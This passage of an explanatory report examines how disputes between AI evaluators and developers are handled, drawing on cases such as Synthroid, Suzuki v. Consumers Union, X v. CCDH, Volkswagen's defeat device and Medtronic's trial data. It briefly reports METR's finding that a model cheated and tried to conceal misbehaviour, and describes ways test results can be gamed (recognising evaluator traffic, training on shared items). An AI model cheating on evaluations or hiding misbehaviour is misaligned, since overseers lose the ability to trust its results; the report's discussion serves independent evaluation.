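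A developer may also raise a valid objection after the deadline. A rule against late objections would have excluded OpenAI's objection to the ARC-AGI-3 harness. The evaluator should check a late objection and publish what it finds, but leave the original result in place and say that the new analysis came afterwards. If the developer could have raised the point earlier, readers may reasonably wonder whether it would have objected if the score had been good.

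Developers can also gain too much influence over the rules. In 2018 the testing firm NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors. According to a US Department of Justice statement, NSS's complaint claimed that the AMTSO standard required a group boycott. Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* (2019) notes that the standard was voluntary on its face and vendors outnumbered testers in AMTSO.

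The court dismissed the antitrust claims in August 2019. According to TechTarget, the judge found that NSS hadn't shown harm to the market or that AMTSO had taken part in the alleged conspiracy. NSS could have amended its complaint but withdrew it that December. In its announcement of the withdrawal (NSS Labs, 2019), NSS said it had found evidence that some vendors were conspiring to avoid independent tests. NSS was not an ideal critic, since it had settled with one of those vendors, CrowdStrike, by retracting a test of its product and admitting that the results were incomplete. The ruling was about weaknesses in the legal complaint, so it doesn't show whether vendors had too much influence over the standard. A standard for AI evaluations would raise the same suspicion if developers held most of the votes, or if they jointly refused to deal with evaluators who didn't follow it.

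### Can the developer train for the test?

Advance notice gives a developer time to prepare, and AMTSO's distinction between kinds of preparation applies here. Users benefit if a developer learns that an evaluator will test medical emergencies and makes its chatbot better at recognising them, but not if the chatbot improves only on the evaluator's cases or only when it detects a test.

Keeping some test cases secret prevents the developer from tuning the system to them, and the evaluator can check whether the secrecy was needed. Suppose the evaluator draws 400 cases at random from a pool, shares 100 with the developer for practice and keeps 300 secret. If the system then fails 5% of the shared cases and 15% of the secret ones, the ten-point gap is more than three times its standard error of about three points. The developer has probably tuned the system to the shared cases, perhaps without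 meaning to, so the evaluator should publish the 15% figure.

It is harder to stop a developer from treating test traffic differently. AVLab's plan suggests that vendors recognise its server by its internet address, so that its tests don't distort their statistics on real threats. The request is sensible, but a vendor that can recognise the tester's traffic could also give the tester special protection. AMTSO forbids this, but the lab has to rely largely on the vendor to obey. An AI developer that knows the evaluator's account could likewise send that account's requests to a better model.

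A good check is to run some of the secret cases through ordinary accounts that the developer doesn't know about. If the model does clearly better on the same cases through the evaluator's known account, the developer should explain why. The evaluator should tell the developer that it will do this, but not when or from which accounts. The check isn't possible for an unreleased model, because the developer provides the only access.

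### Adversarial collaboration

A methodology agreement settles how one side will run a test, but two sides that have already published conflicting findings may do better to run the next study together. The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman tried this in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001) and proposed a procedure for others to follow.

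They disagreed about a famous puzzle. After reading a description of Linda, an outspoken woman concerned about social justice, many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 such women fit each description and worded the question so that nobody could misread "and". Kahneman expected the error to persist under some of Hertwig's wordings. Mellers was the arbiter.

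In their procedure, the two sides first design a study together and tell the arbiter what they expect. Each tries to name results that would change its mind, and says in advance how it would interpret a result that went against it. Since the first study probably won't settle the matter, each side can propose a follow-up once the results are in. The arbiter controls the data and settles disagreements along the way. Everyone signs the final paper, but if they still disagree about what the results mean, each side writes its own comment, within a length limit set in advance. If one side withdraws, the arbiter can publish with the other.

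Asking for numbers out of 100 didn't remove the error by itself. But when the researchers also took out the unrelated options around the two key ones, the error disappeared with Hertwig's wordings. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted this differently, but they both accepted the results and knew that a detail of the questionnaire mattered.

Kahneman had more success with a later dispute. He and Angus Deaton had reported that happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. With Mellers again involved, Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed Killingsworth's data in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people. Kahneman and Deaton had missed the continued rise among happier people because their yes-or-no questions couldn't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy.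 Disputes over AI evaluations can have the same cause, as when one side counts failures and the other grades their severity.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent example is much larger. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature* in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium worked with the leading supporters of two theories to test them. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how closely the parts of a system are integrated, and the theory's supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

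The supporters and a group of neutral researchers registered the design, the predictions and how they would interpret possible results. The neutral researchers then recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They used three recording methods because each has different limitations.

| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
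|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the image? | At the back | In the prefrontal cortex as well | In both, but the prefrontal cortex held little about some features |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image is visible | A burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes | Some areas at the back stayed active throughout, and the second burst was mostly missing |
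| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible | The front and the back, briefly | The front and early visual areas did, but there was no sustained synchrony at the back |

Some of each theory's predictions held, but at least one that its supporters had chosen as important failed. We can't tell from the study which theory is better overall, partly because nobody had agreed how much weight to give each prediction. An AI evaluator and a developer could avoid that problem by choosing one main prediction and treating the others as secondary.

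The two camps hardly changed their positions. In their separate comments, each emphasised the results that suited its theory and gave reasons why its failed predictions mattered less. The wider dispute continued too, and after the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Still, because the predictions were registered, neither camp can easily deny having made the ones that failed. Readers with no stake in either theory can check the predictions against the results, and an AI evaluator mainly needs to convince readers like them.

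The project took about seven years from its first planning meeting to publication. At that pace, an AI model would be out of use long before its evaluation results appeared.

### When the method would suit an AI dispute

None of the AI disputes described so far led to an adversarial collaboration, though others may have. OpenAI and ARC Prize came fairly close, since each ran tests in response to the other, but they didn't design a study together or record rival predictions.

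The dispute over ChatGPT Health would have been a good candidate for a jointly agreed test. OpenAI and the researchers disagreed about whether the chatbot's advice would improve if it could ask follow-up questions, which an experiment could settle. Suppose OpenAI had predicted that follow-up questions would cut under-triage from 50% to 20%, and the researchers had predicted no change. Physicians chosen by an arbiter could have written new emergency cases, including the patient's answers to likely questions, and judged the advice without knowing which format had produced it.

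About 40 independent cases in each format would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, at the usual 5% significance level. If under-triage fell only to 40%, that would count against OpenAI's prediction, but 40 cases are too few to show whether it had fallen at all. The two sides should therefore decide beforehand what they would conclude from a result in between. They could finish the study in weeks, because collecting the responses takes hours and most of the work is writing and judging the cases. Even so, they should agree to test whichever version of the product is current on a fixed date, or each new release will give someone a reason to start again.

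The arbiter's powers matter more when one side is a company than when both sides are professors. A developer can make part of the test impossible by withholding access, and its lawyers may ask for the right to approve the paper. The arbiter needs a written right to keep the data and publish if the developer pulls out. If the dispute depends on the company's own logs, as with Meta's 0.02% figure, the arbiter also needs enough access to check how the company produced the numbers. A developer that refuses these terms is asking for an ordinary joint project that it controls.

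Both sides also have to want an answer. A developer whose product is selling well may be content with uncertainty, and a joint study gives it a respectable reason to say the question is still under investigation. It helps to set a deadline and for the evaluator to keep its original finding public during the study.

A joint study is a poor fit for some disputes. Another experiment would not have settled the COMPAS dispute, which was about which kind of error makes a score unfair. A journalist also does not need a joint study to show that a chatbot can produce sexual role-play with a child. If a failure could hurt someone soon, the evaluator should report it now and can offer to study its frequency afterwards.

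## Can a developer block or delay an unfavourable finding?

An evaluator can report a dangerous failure promptly only if it is free to publish. A developer can limit that freedom through a contract, a lawsuit, or a technical argument prolonged until few people care about the answer.

### METR's agreement with OpenAI

An evaluator that tests a public product through an ordinary account doesn't usually need the developer's approval to publish, but one that wants unreleased models or internal information generally has to sign an agreement. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model, and information about incidents inside OpenAI. In return, it accepted the non-disclosure agreement and approval requirement mentioned earlier. METR wrote that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" any conclusion about risk that relied on information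 the public didn't have. METR was free to publish anything based only on information that is now public.

METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential material and would not judge the conclusions. It also says it did not change any conclusion or its tone because of the review. The post includes unflattering findings, such as Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, which supports this account. But its overall conclusion suited OpenAI, so we can't tell how the review would have gone if METR had found that Sol was too dangerous to release. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

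Terms like these also make a series of evaluations hard to interpret, because someone who reads nine reassuring reports cannot tell whether a developer blocked a tenth.

### The thyroid drug study

A company did use such a power in a dispute over Synthroid, the best-selling thyroid hormone pill. In 1987 its maker, Flint Laboratories, approached Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) about comparing it with three competitors. *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA (Rennie, 1997), reports that both sides expected the comparison to favour Synthroid. Their contract set out the design and analysis in detail. It also said the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent". Dong assumed this clause was routine.

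By the end of 1990 the study had shown that the four pills were bioequivalent, meaning roughly that the body absorbs the same amount of the drug from each at the same rate. Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It listed scores of supposed faults, including failures to follow procedures the protocol had never required, and criticised statistical methods it had agreed to. Two university investigations found only minor problems. The records helped Dong because the company's own representatives had inspected the work about three times a year.

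JAMA accepted the paper and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995. Boots was then up for sale, and bad news about its most important drug could have lowered the price. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reports that Boots invoked the clause and that the university refused to defend the researchers if the company sued. Dong withdrew the paper less than two weeks before publication. Rennie argues that the university could instead have asked a judge to rule on whether the clause was reasonable.

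Company employees then published their own analysis of Dong's data, reaching the opposite conclusion, in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. They had adjusted the results for each patient's baseline hormone level, which Dong's team considered inappropriate, partly because it produced negative hormone values. The company's argument was worth considering, since hormone already in a patient's blood can hide a difference between pills, and the FDA later adopted a baseline correction for studies of this drug in healthy volunteers. But readers needed to see both analyses to judge the argument, and the contract let the company publish its own while blocking Dong's.

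The company stopped opposing publication in November 1996, after The Wall Street Journal published an exposé and the FDA found that the company's marketing of Synthroid had broken the law. JAMA published the study in April 1997, more than six years after the results came in. Dong's team had estimated that switching to the other pills could save $356 million a year. At that rate, the 27-month delay from the original publication date would have cost patients and insurers about $800 million if every patient would otherwise have switched at once. The real figure was surely lower, but the estimate suggests why the delay was worth so much to the company.

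### The Remune dispute

Researchers in a later dispute had a better contract. The Immune Response Corporation sponsored a 2,527-patient trial of Remune, a treatment meant to strengthen the body's defences against HIV. The researchers, led by James Kahn of UCSF and Stephen Lagakos of Harvard, found that Remune did not slow the disease or prolong life.

The company objected that the researchers' analysis neglected a group of about 250 patients in whom Remune seemed to reduce the amount of virus in the blood. When the two sides couldn't agree on how to present this, the company withheld part of the data and sought $7 million to $10 million from the university in arbitration. But the contract allowed the researchers to publish, and they did in JAMA in November 2000, using the data they had.

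The company's objection might have justified another trial, but it couldn't overturn the main result, because less virus in a tenth of the patients is not evidence that patients stayed healthier or lived longer. The researchers had the right to publish, but that didn't give them the missing data, so a contract also needs to specify who holds the data.

### Suzuki v. Consumers Union

Consumers Union, the nonprofit publisher of Consumer Reports, buys the products it tests, so manufacturers have no contract they can use to stop it. In 1988 it tested the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle, on a course that required a sudden swerve around an obstacle and back into the lane. The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2003) gives the sequence of runs.

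| Date | Course | Driver | Result for the Samurai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Standard | Sheehan | 16 runs, no tip |
| 20 April | Standard | Small | 21 runs, no tip |
| 20 April | Standard | Pittle | Tipped on run 10 |
| 26 April | Modified | Wood | Tipped on run 15 |
| 26 April | Modified | Small | Tipped on run 2 |
| 12 May | Modified | Small | Tipped on run 5 |
| 12 May | Modified | Wood | Tipped on run 2 |

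Sheehan and Small, both test drivers, rated the Samurai at least as highly as the other vehicles that day. A former employee later testified that the magazine's editorial director then said, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." Pittle, who tipped it, was the technical director, not a test driver. To reproduce his tip, Consumers Union shortened the distance before the obstacle from 60 feet to 50 and moved the obstacle three feet left. No other vehicle tipped on the modified course. The magazine rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable".

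Changing the course was a reasonable way to investigate a suspected fault, and the magazine told its readers about the change. The tips show that the Samurai could roll over in a sharp emergency turn, but the comparison with other vehicles is weaker. The Samurai tipped in 4 of 24 runs on the modified course, counting each driver's runs up to the first tip. The Isuzu Trooper never tipped, but it made only four runs. A vehicle that tips in one run out of six has a 48% chance of completing four runs without tipping, so the Trooper's record is weak evidence by itself. This calculation is rough because the drivers and the Samurai's suspension varied, and it leaves out several other vehicles that also stayed upright. Giving every vehicle the same number of runs, fixed in advance, would have made the comparison much stronger.

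Suzuki sued in 1996, after Consumer Reports said in an anniversary issue that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". Suzuki sought $60 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*.

### What "actual malice" means

To win, Suzuki had to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. In American law this means the publisher knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Disliking the company or hoping its product will fail isn't enough.

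An earlier case against the same magazine shows how courts distinguish honest error from malice. In 1970 Consumer Reports wrote that the sound of instruments played through a Bose loudspeaker wandered "about the room". The engineer who tested it had heard the sound move along the wall between the two speakers. The trial judge ruled for Bose because he didn't believe the engineer's explanation of the wording. An appeals court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). It considered the phrase a poor description of something hard to describe, but not proof of a knowing falsehood. It also required appeal judges to examine the evidence of malice themselves rather than simply defer to the trial judge.

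The Supreme Court didn't decide whether companies must prove actual malice when the claim is about a product rather than a person's or company's reputation. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that supporters of the standard read the ruling as implicitly accepting it. Suzuki accepted the standard for its appeal, so the appeals court didn't settle the question either.

### Why Suzuki's case went ahead

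The trial court had dismissed Suzuki's case, but two of the three appeal judges voted to let a jury hear it. Without deciding the question themselves, they thought a jury could reasonably conclude that Consumers Union had rigged the test, given the timing of the new course, the repeated runs until the Samurai tipped, and the staff's reactions. Consumers Union also had heavy debts from a new headquarters and had used the Samurai story in fundraising. The judges said that a financial motive by itself couldn't prove malice but could support the other evidence.

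Much of the damage to Consumers Union came from its own records. A video of the modified test recorded the head of car testing saying "That looked pretty good" after a vehicle tipped, and a technician saying "All right Ricky baby". Five employees signed a statement attributing the second remark to the former employee who had testified against them, but one of the five later admitted that he had said it himself. A note written and dated before the course changed, with the reason for the change and the number of runs for each vehicle, would have helped Consumers Union far more than explanations years later.

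Consumers Union's published answers to critics helped its defence. The road-safety regulator NHTSA had found that the Samurai's rollover record was within the range of most similar vehicles. Consumers Union replied in print that the regulator seemed to be using fatal rollovers, and that in data on single-vehicle accidents the Samurai rolled over 64% of the time, more than any other vehicle. The court treated this detailed reply as evidence against the charge that Consumers Union was avoiding the truth. But Consumers Union hadn't answered NHTSA's other objection, that the results depended on the driver's skill, and the court gave this omission as a second reason to let the case proceed.

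In a dissent joined by ten other judges, Judge Alex Kozinski pointed out that the magazine had disclosed the change of course and its use of human drivers, and he argued that the answer to a badly designed experiment is a better one. He also warned that determined lawyers could pick apart any consumer review in front of a jury. The disclosure argument is persuasive for the original article, but less so for the anniversary issue, which left out the severe conditions in which the Samurai had tipped. Judge Graber, who voted with the majority, would have let the jury consider only two of the disputed statements, including the one with "easily".

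The case never reached a jury. Under a 2004 settlement, reproduced in The Auto Channel's *Suzuki and Consumers Union Agree to Settle Lawsuit* (2004), Suzuki received no money and both sides kept their views of the test. Consumers Union retracted nothing, but clarified that "easily" referred only to the severe turns in its test, not to routine driving. Even so, Kozinski cited a report that Consumers Union had spent more than $10 million by September 1999 defending itself against Suzuki and Isuzu, which had brought a similar case. Few AI evaluators could afford such a defence, even if their findings were correct.

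### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

A company can also sue over how a critic obtained its data. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, published reports about harmful content on the social network X, formerly Twitter. One estimated that ten reinstated accounts would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. X Corp. sued in July 2023. According to *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024), the company called CCDH's methods flawed and its data cherry-picked, but didn't sue for defamation. Instead, it claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by scraping (automatically collecting) posts, and had used another organisation's login to access a database of posts. It blamed CCDH for losses of at least tens of millions of dollars, mostly in advertising.

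CCDH named its scraping tool in the report, and X used that as evidence of the breach. An AI evaluator faces the same problem if it fully describes a method that the developer's terms partly forbid.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He relied partly on California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets courts quickly dismiss weak claims aimed at speech on public issues. Breyer reasoned, in a part of the ruling quoted by Naham on the news site Law&Crime, that X would have lost nothing if CCDH had scraped the posts and then kept quiet, so the damages came from the reports rather than the scraping.

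The ruling doesn't give researchers a general right to ignore terms of service. The case would be different if a developer asked only for the cost of the unauthorised access, or closed the evaluator's account. X has appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 30 September 2026 and has yet to decide, according to *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, a case page from the Knight Institute, a free-speech group that supports CCDH's side. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges appeared sceptical of X's claims, but questions at a hearing don't reliably predict a ruling. CCDH has been defending the case for more than three years.

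### Volkswagen's technical explanations

Volkswagen delayed the consequences of an unfavourable test without suing anyone. In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met it on the road as well.

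Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions explained the difference. This explanation was plausible because hills, temperature and speed do affect emissions. In December 2014 the company began recalling nearly 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. California's regulator tested updated cars the following spring and found that their emissions were still too high.

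The argument ended only when regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In September 2015, 16 months after the researchers published, the company admitted that it had installed a "defeat device", software that recognised the official test and turned up the emission controls while it ran. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017, it also admitted that employees had hidden the software while appearing to cooperate.

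The BMW had met the limit on most of the same kinds of road, which should have made people suspicious of the explanation about driving conditions. An evaluator can test such explanations more quickly by asking the developer what each one predicts. For example, if hills caused the excess, it should have disappeared on flat roads. The developer should name a test and a date for running it, and the finding should stay public in the meantime.

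A much shorter delay would be enough for an AI developer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol within about two months, so a developer that disputed a finding for that long could then say it was about an old model. The regulators could also keep Volkswagen's next product off the market, a power that most AI evaluators lack.

### Evaluators who depend on the developer for access

A developer may be able to discourage unfavourable findings without a veto if the evaluator wants future access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Meredith Whittaker on how researchers who depend on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them future access, even if nobody censors them. The Uhura benchmark, for instance, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in African languages with the help of free credits from OpenAI.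 There is no sign that the credits affected the results, but they gave OpenAI control over a resource that the next evaluation might need.

Adan and colleagues examined who controlled the test design, computing power, funding and model access in twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for the other resources were at most partially independent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, as the researchers acknowledge, because their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat the tests. Direct evidence of self-censorship is hard to find because evaluators who soften their wording to protect a relationship are unlikely to disclose it.

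Restricted access also makes a finding easier to attack. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two evaluators, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With so little time, an evaluator can't easily rerun a test or investigate a strange result, so it may miss a dangerous ability or exaggerate one. A developer that sets such a deadline has weak grounds to complain later that the evaluator should have done more checks.

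### Guaranteed access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for external evaluators to get "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They propose three levels. At the lowest, the evaluator can only send requests to the model and read its outputs. The middle level adds substantial information about the system and some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. At the highest, the evaluator can fully examine the model's internal workings and retrain it.

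Defined levels of access would make it easier to see when a developer has offered too little. More access increases the risk that an evaluator leaks trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, so the highest level makes sense only for some evaluations. Controlled interfaces can reduce this risk by letting evaluators study a model's internals without receiving a copy of it.

A guarantee of access would also have to prevent the developer from choosing only friendly evaluators. A public body could decide who qualifies, set a minimum testing period, and allow the developer to withdraw access only for a breach of security or of the agreed terms. Evaluators would still need a right to publish, because an evaluator with guaranteed access can be barred from publishing.

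### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop supported "safe harbours", which are promises or laws that protect outside testers from legal action. Software security researchers already have some protection of this kind. One speaker, Harley Geiger, argued that the law should also explicitly protect people who test for other problems, such as discrimination and harmful outputs.

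A developer can itself offer a safe harbour by promising not to sue testers or suspend their accounts for breaking its terms during good-faith research. This would have helped with a claim like X's, but not with one like Suzuki's, which was about what the tester published. Evaluators also need protection from claims of that second kind. Anti-SLAPP laws can help by ending a weak case before it becomes expensive, though not every US state has one. The actual-malice standard is also American. In an English libel case, the publisher generally has to prove that a damaging statement of fact was true.

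"Good faith" needs a definition, preferably one based on conduct. Otherwise the two sides will spend years arguing about the tester's motives, as they did over the Samurai. A tester could qualify by using its own accounts, avoiding other people's private data, keeping its records, and privately reporting any flaw that criminals could exploit before publishing the details. This definition would still protect an evaluator that hoped to find a failure, but not one that invented a result.

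### Publication terms signed before testing

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before it starts work, when the developer still wants the evaluation and neither side knows the result. The University of California's rules in the thyroid case sensibly allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment, plus 60 more if it wanted to file a patent. Dong's contract broke those rules, but the university didn't require central review of such contracts at the time. An evaluator should have a lawyer check its contract for the weak terms below.

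| Subject | Weak term | Better term |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The developer must consent to publication | The evaluator may publish after 30 days |
| Confidential material | The developer decides what is confidential | The contract lists what the developer can remove, and a neutral lawyer settles disputes |
| Removed passages | The evaluator can't mention them | The report marks each removal and says whether it affects a conclusion |
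| Existence of the test | Secret unless the developer agrees | The evaluator may always say that it tested the model |
| Data | The developer keeps them | The evaluator keeps the prompts, outputs and scores |
| Access | The developer can end it at any time | Access lasts until a fixed date after publication |

The review period is for protecting secrets and correcting facts (the next section covers the developer's right of reply). A developer may still refuse to sign and offer access to a more compliant evaluator, so these terms would work best alongside guaranteed access. Until access is guaranteed, an evaluator that accepts restrictions can protect part of its work by running separate tests on the public version of the model, through accounts it pays for itself. It should keep those results apart from anything it learned in confidence, so that it can publish them even if the developer blocks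 the rest.

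## What should be published, and how should the developer reply?

An evaluator that has kept its right to publish must still decide how much to publish. If it releases only a headline figure and a paragraph on the method, the developer can raise almost any objection, and readers can't check whether the objection is valid.

### What a critic needs to check a finding

| What the evaluator publishes | What a critic can check |
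|---|---|
| Exact prompts, including any answer instructions | Whether the wording pushed the system towards failure |
| Version, dates, settings and harness code | Whether the test conditions fit the claim |
| Full transcripts | Whether the outputs scored as failures really were failures |
| Scoring rules and code, with the version and prompt of any AI judge | Whether another scorer would reach the same verdicts |
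| The result for every case | Whether a few cases produce the whole finding |
| Excluded cases, with reasons | Whether the missing cases could change the result |
| Funding, contract terms and other ties to the developer | Who could influence or block the report |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues, for instance, could rerun the ChatGPT Health study because the original researchers had released their vignettes.

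Much of this list also appears in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute and published by ISED, a Canadian government department. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as "a case for maximum transparency". At a minimum, the Canadian institute wants evaluators to state the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. If an AI judge did the scoring, evaluators should also say how far people checked its scores. The minimum doesn't include transcripts or the result for each case, which are often what a critic needs most.

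The guidance recommends a confidence interval for almost every result. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, for example, has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that gets 87 right may not be better, because the two intervals overlap. This is a sensible warning, but results for each question can show more clearly whether one model is better. The intervals would also overlap if two models answered the same 100 questions and scored 83 and 91. If the second model got everything right that the first did, plus eight more, all eight questions on which they differ favour the second. Two equally good models would produce such a one-sided split only 0.8% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸). But the same scores could come from 16 questions that only the second model got right and eight that only the first did. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.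 Readers who see only the totals can't tell which happened.

A list of exclusions lets readers work out how much the excluded cases could change the result. Suppose an evaluator drops 23 of 500 problems and the model solves 400 of the remaining 477. The reported rate is 83.9%, but the rate on all 500 could be anywhere from 80%, if the model would have failed all 23, to 84.6%, if it would have solved them all.

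Contract terms are harder to get. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, developers and evaluators generally negotiate these contracts case by case and keep the terms, and sometimes the evaluator's name, confidential. More openness seems feasible, since OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release.

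### What to withhold, and what to publish instead

The Canadian guidance lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold. The first is dangerous content, such as test questions whose answers explain how to make a weapon. The second is a collection of successful jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), which would let anyone misuse the model. The third is ordinary test items, because developers may collect them from the web as training data, and a model trained on them can score well without being any more capable. Trade secrets aren't on the list, but they are a common reason for withholding material when an evaluator has had inside access.

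These reasons rarely justify withholding everything. A question about nerve agents may be too dangerous to print, but the evaluator can usually disclose how many such questions there were, who wrote them and how it scored them. ISED advises evaluators to describe how they built and validated a dangerous dataset, and possibly to add invented sample items. Readers also need to know that something is missing. The US government's auditing standards require an audit report to state the nature of any confidential information it omits, according to GAO's *Report Content*.

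Different readers can get different amounts of detail. The Canadian guidance distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board and sometimes its regulators see the full audit report, while the public gets a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

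*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends that a third party attest to evidence the public can't see. This inspector should say what they examined, not merely that the test is sound, and ideally should choose a random sample of the hidden cases and score it again. If they check 60 cases and find no faulty ones, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the hidden cases are faulty (three divided by 60). The inspection should also cover the evaluator's own secret methods. Brundage and colleagues want other auditors to be able to reproduce the key steps of an audit, but make an exception for techniques unique to the auditor. If such a technique produced the finding, nobody outside could check the finding without an inspection.

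ISED recommends that evaluators hold back some test items to keep them out of training data, and that impartial third parties look after them. How many to hold back is an open question, but the guidance argues that the proportion must be large, since a developer can use the published items to generate similar ones for training. The US agency NIST now has a programme that tests models on data they haven't been exposed to, starting with models that process both images and text, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports.

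A developer has to see a failure to dispute it, so the evaluator can give the developer the transcripts of the failures that the report relies on and then replace those cases in the secret set. When the evaluator retires the test, it should publish all the items that aren't dangerous, so that anyone can compare them with the hash it published beforehand. It helps to announce the retirement date at the start, say 18 months after the first report, because the evaluator could otherwise claim indefinitely that the test is still in use.

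### What Medtronic's data settled

The medical company Medtronic once released far more than most AI evaluators or developers do. It sells a protein called rhBMP-2, which surgeons use to help bones in the spine fuse instead of grafting bone from the patient's hip. Critics suspected that papers on company-funded trials had underreported the protein's harms, possibly including cancer. In August 2011 Medtronic agreed to give its trial data to Yale University.

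*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) describes how Yale chose teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University and gave both the same patient-level data from 17 trials with 2,091 participants. The teams didn't discuss their methods with each other, and they sent any questions for Medtronic through Yale. A Medtronic representative and Yale's own reviewers could comment on the draft reports. Both teams published in June 2013, about 18 months after they received the data.

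The data showed that the published papers had not given a full account of harms. University of York (2013) reported that only about 18.5% of the adverse events recorded in the randomised trials had appeared in the published literature. The published results on how well the product worked were much more reliable.

The teams agreed less about what the data meant. The table gives some of their risk ratios for rhBMP-2 compared with the control treatment, with 95% intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

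| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Bones fused at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) for one surgical approach, 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) for another |
| Cancer at 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer at 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York found a significant improvement in fusion and Oregon didn't, mostly because York pooled all the surgical approaches and Oregon analysed them separately. Combining Oregon's two estimates in the standard way gives about 1.10, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.25, which is close to York's result. The teams' cancer results nearly agreed at 48 months, but only Oregon reported the alarming figure at 24 months. Cancer was rare in both groups and the cases varied in type, so neither team considered the evidence conclusive. York concluded that the product helped bones fuse but reduced pain too little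 to matter to patients, while Oregon saw no proven advantage and possibly important harms. Low and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the two reviews.

More analysis couldn't fix flaws in the trials themselves. In the Oregon review, *Effectiveness and harms of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 in spine fusion*, Fu, Selph and colleagues point out that the outcome assessors knew which treatment each patient had received, and that the trials were poor at detecting harms. Transcripts of an AI evaluation have the same limitation. A critic can rescore every answer in the ChatGPT Health study, but the transcripts can't show what the chatbot would have advised if the patient had been able to reply.

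Even this unusually open project left gaps in its public record. The teams registered short versions of their plans, without the detailed analysis, more than two months after the data arrived. The trade publication RYOrtho reported that Medtronic had provided $2.5 million for the reviews without conditions, whereas Low and colleagues wrote that the funders had no financial interest in the product. They may have meant an intermediary that passed the money on, but readers need to know its original source.

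### Consumer Reports' car seat tests

In January 2007, Consumer Reports had to withdraw a test of 12 infant car seats because the regulator found an error in the data. The magazine had put the seats through simulated crashes and called most of them unsafe. Consumer Reports (2007) described seats that twisted violently or flew off their bases, in one case throwing a test dummy 30 feet across the lab.

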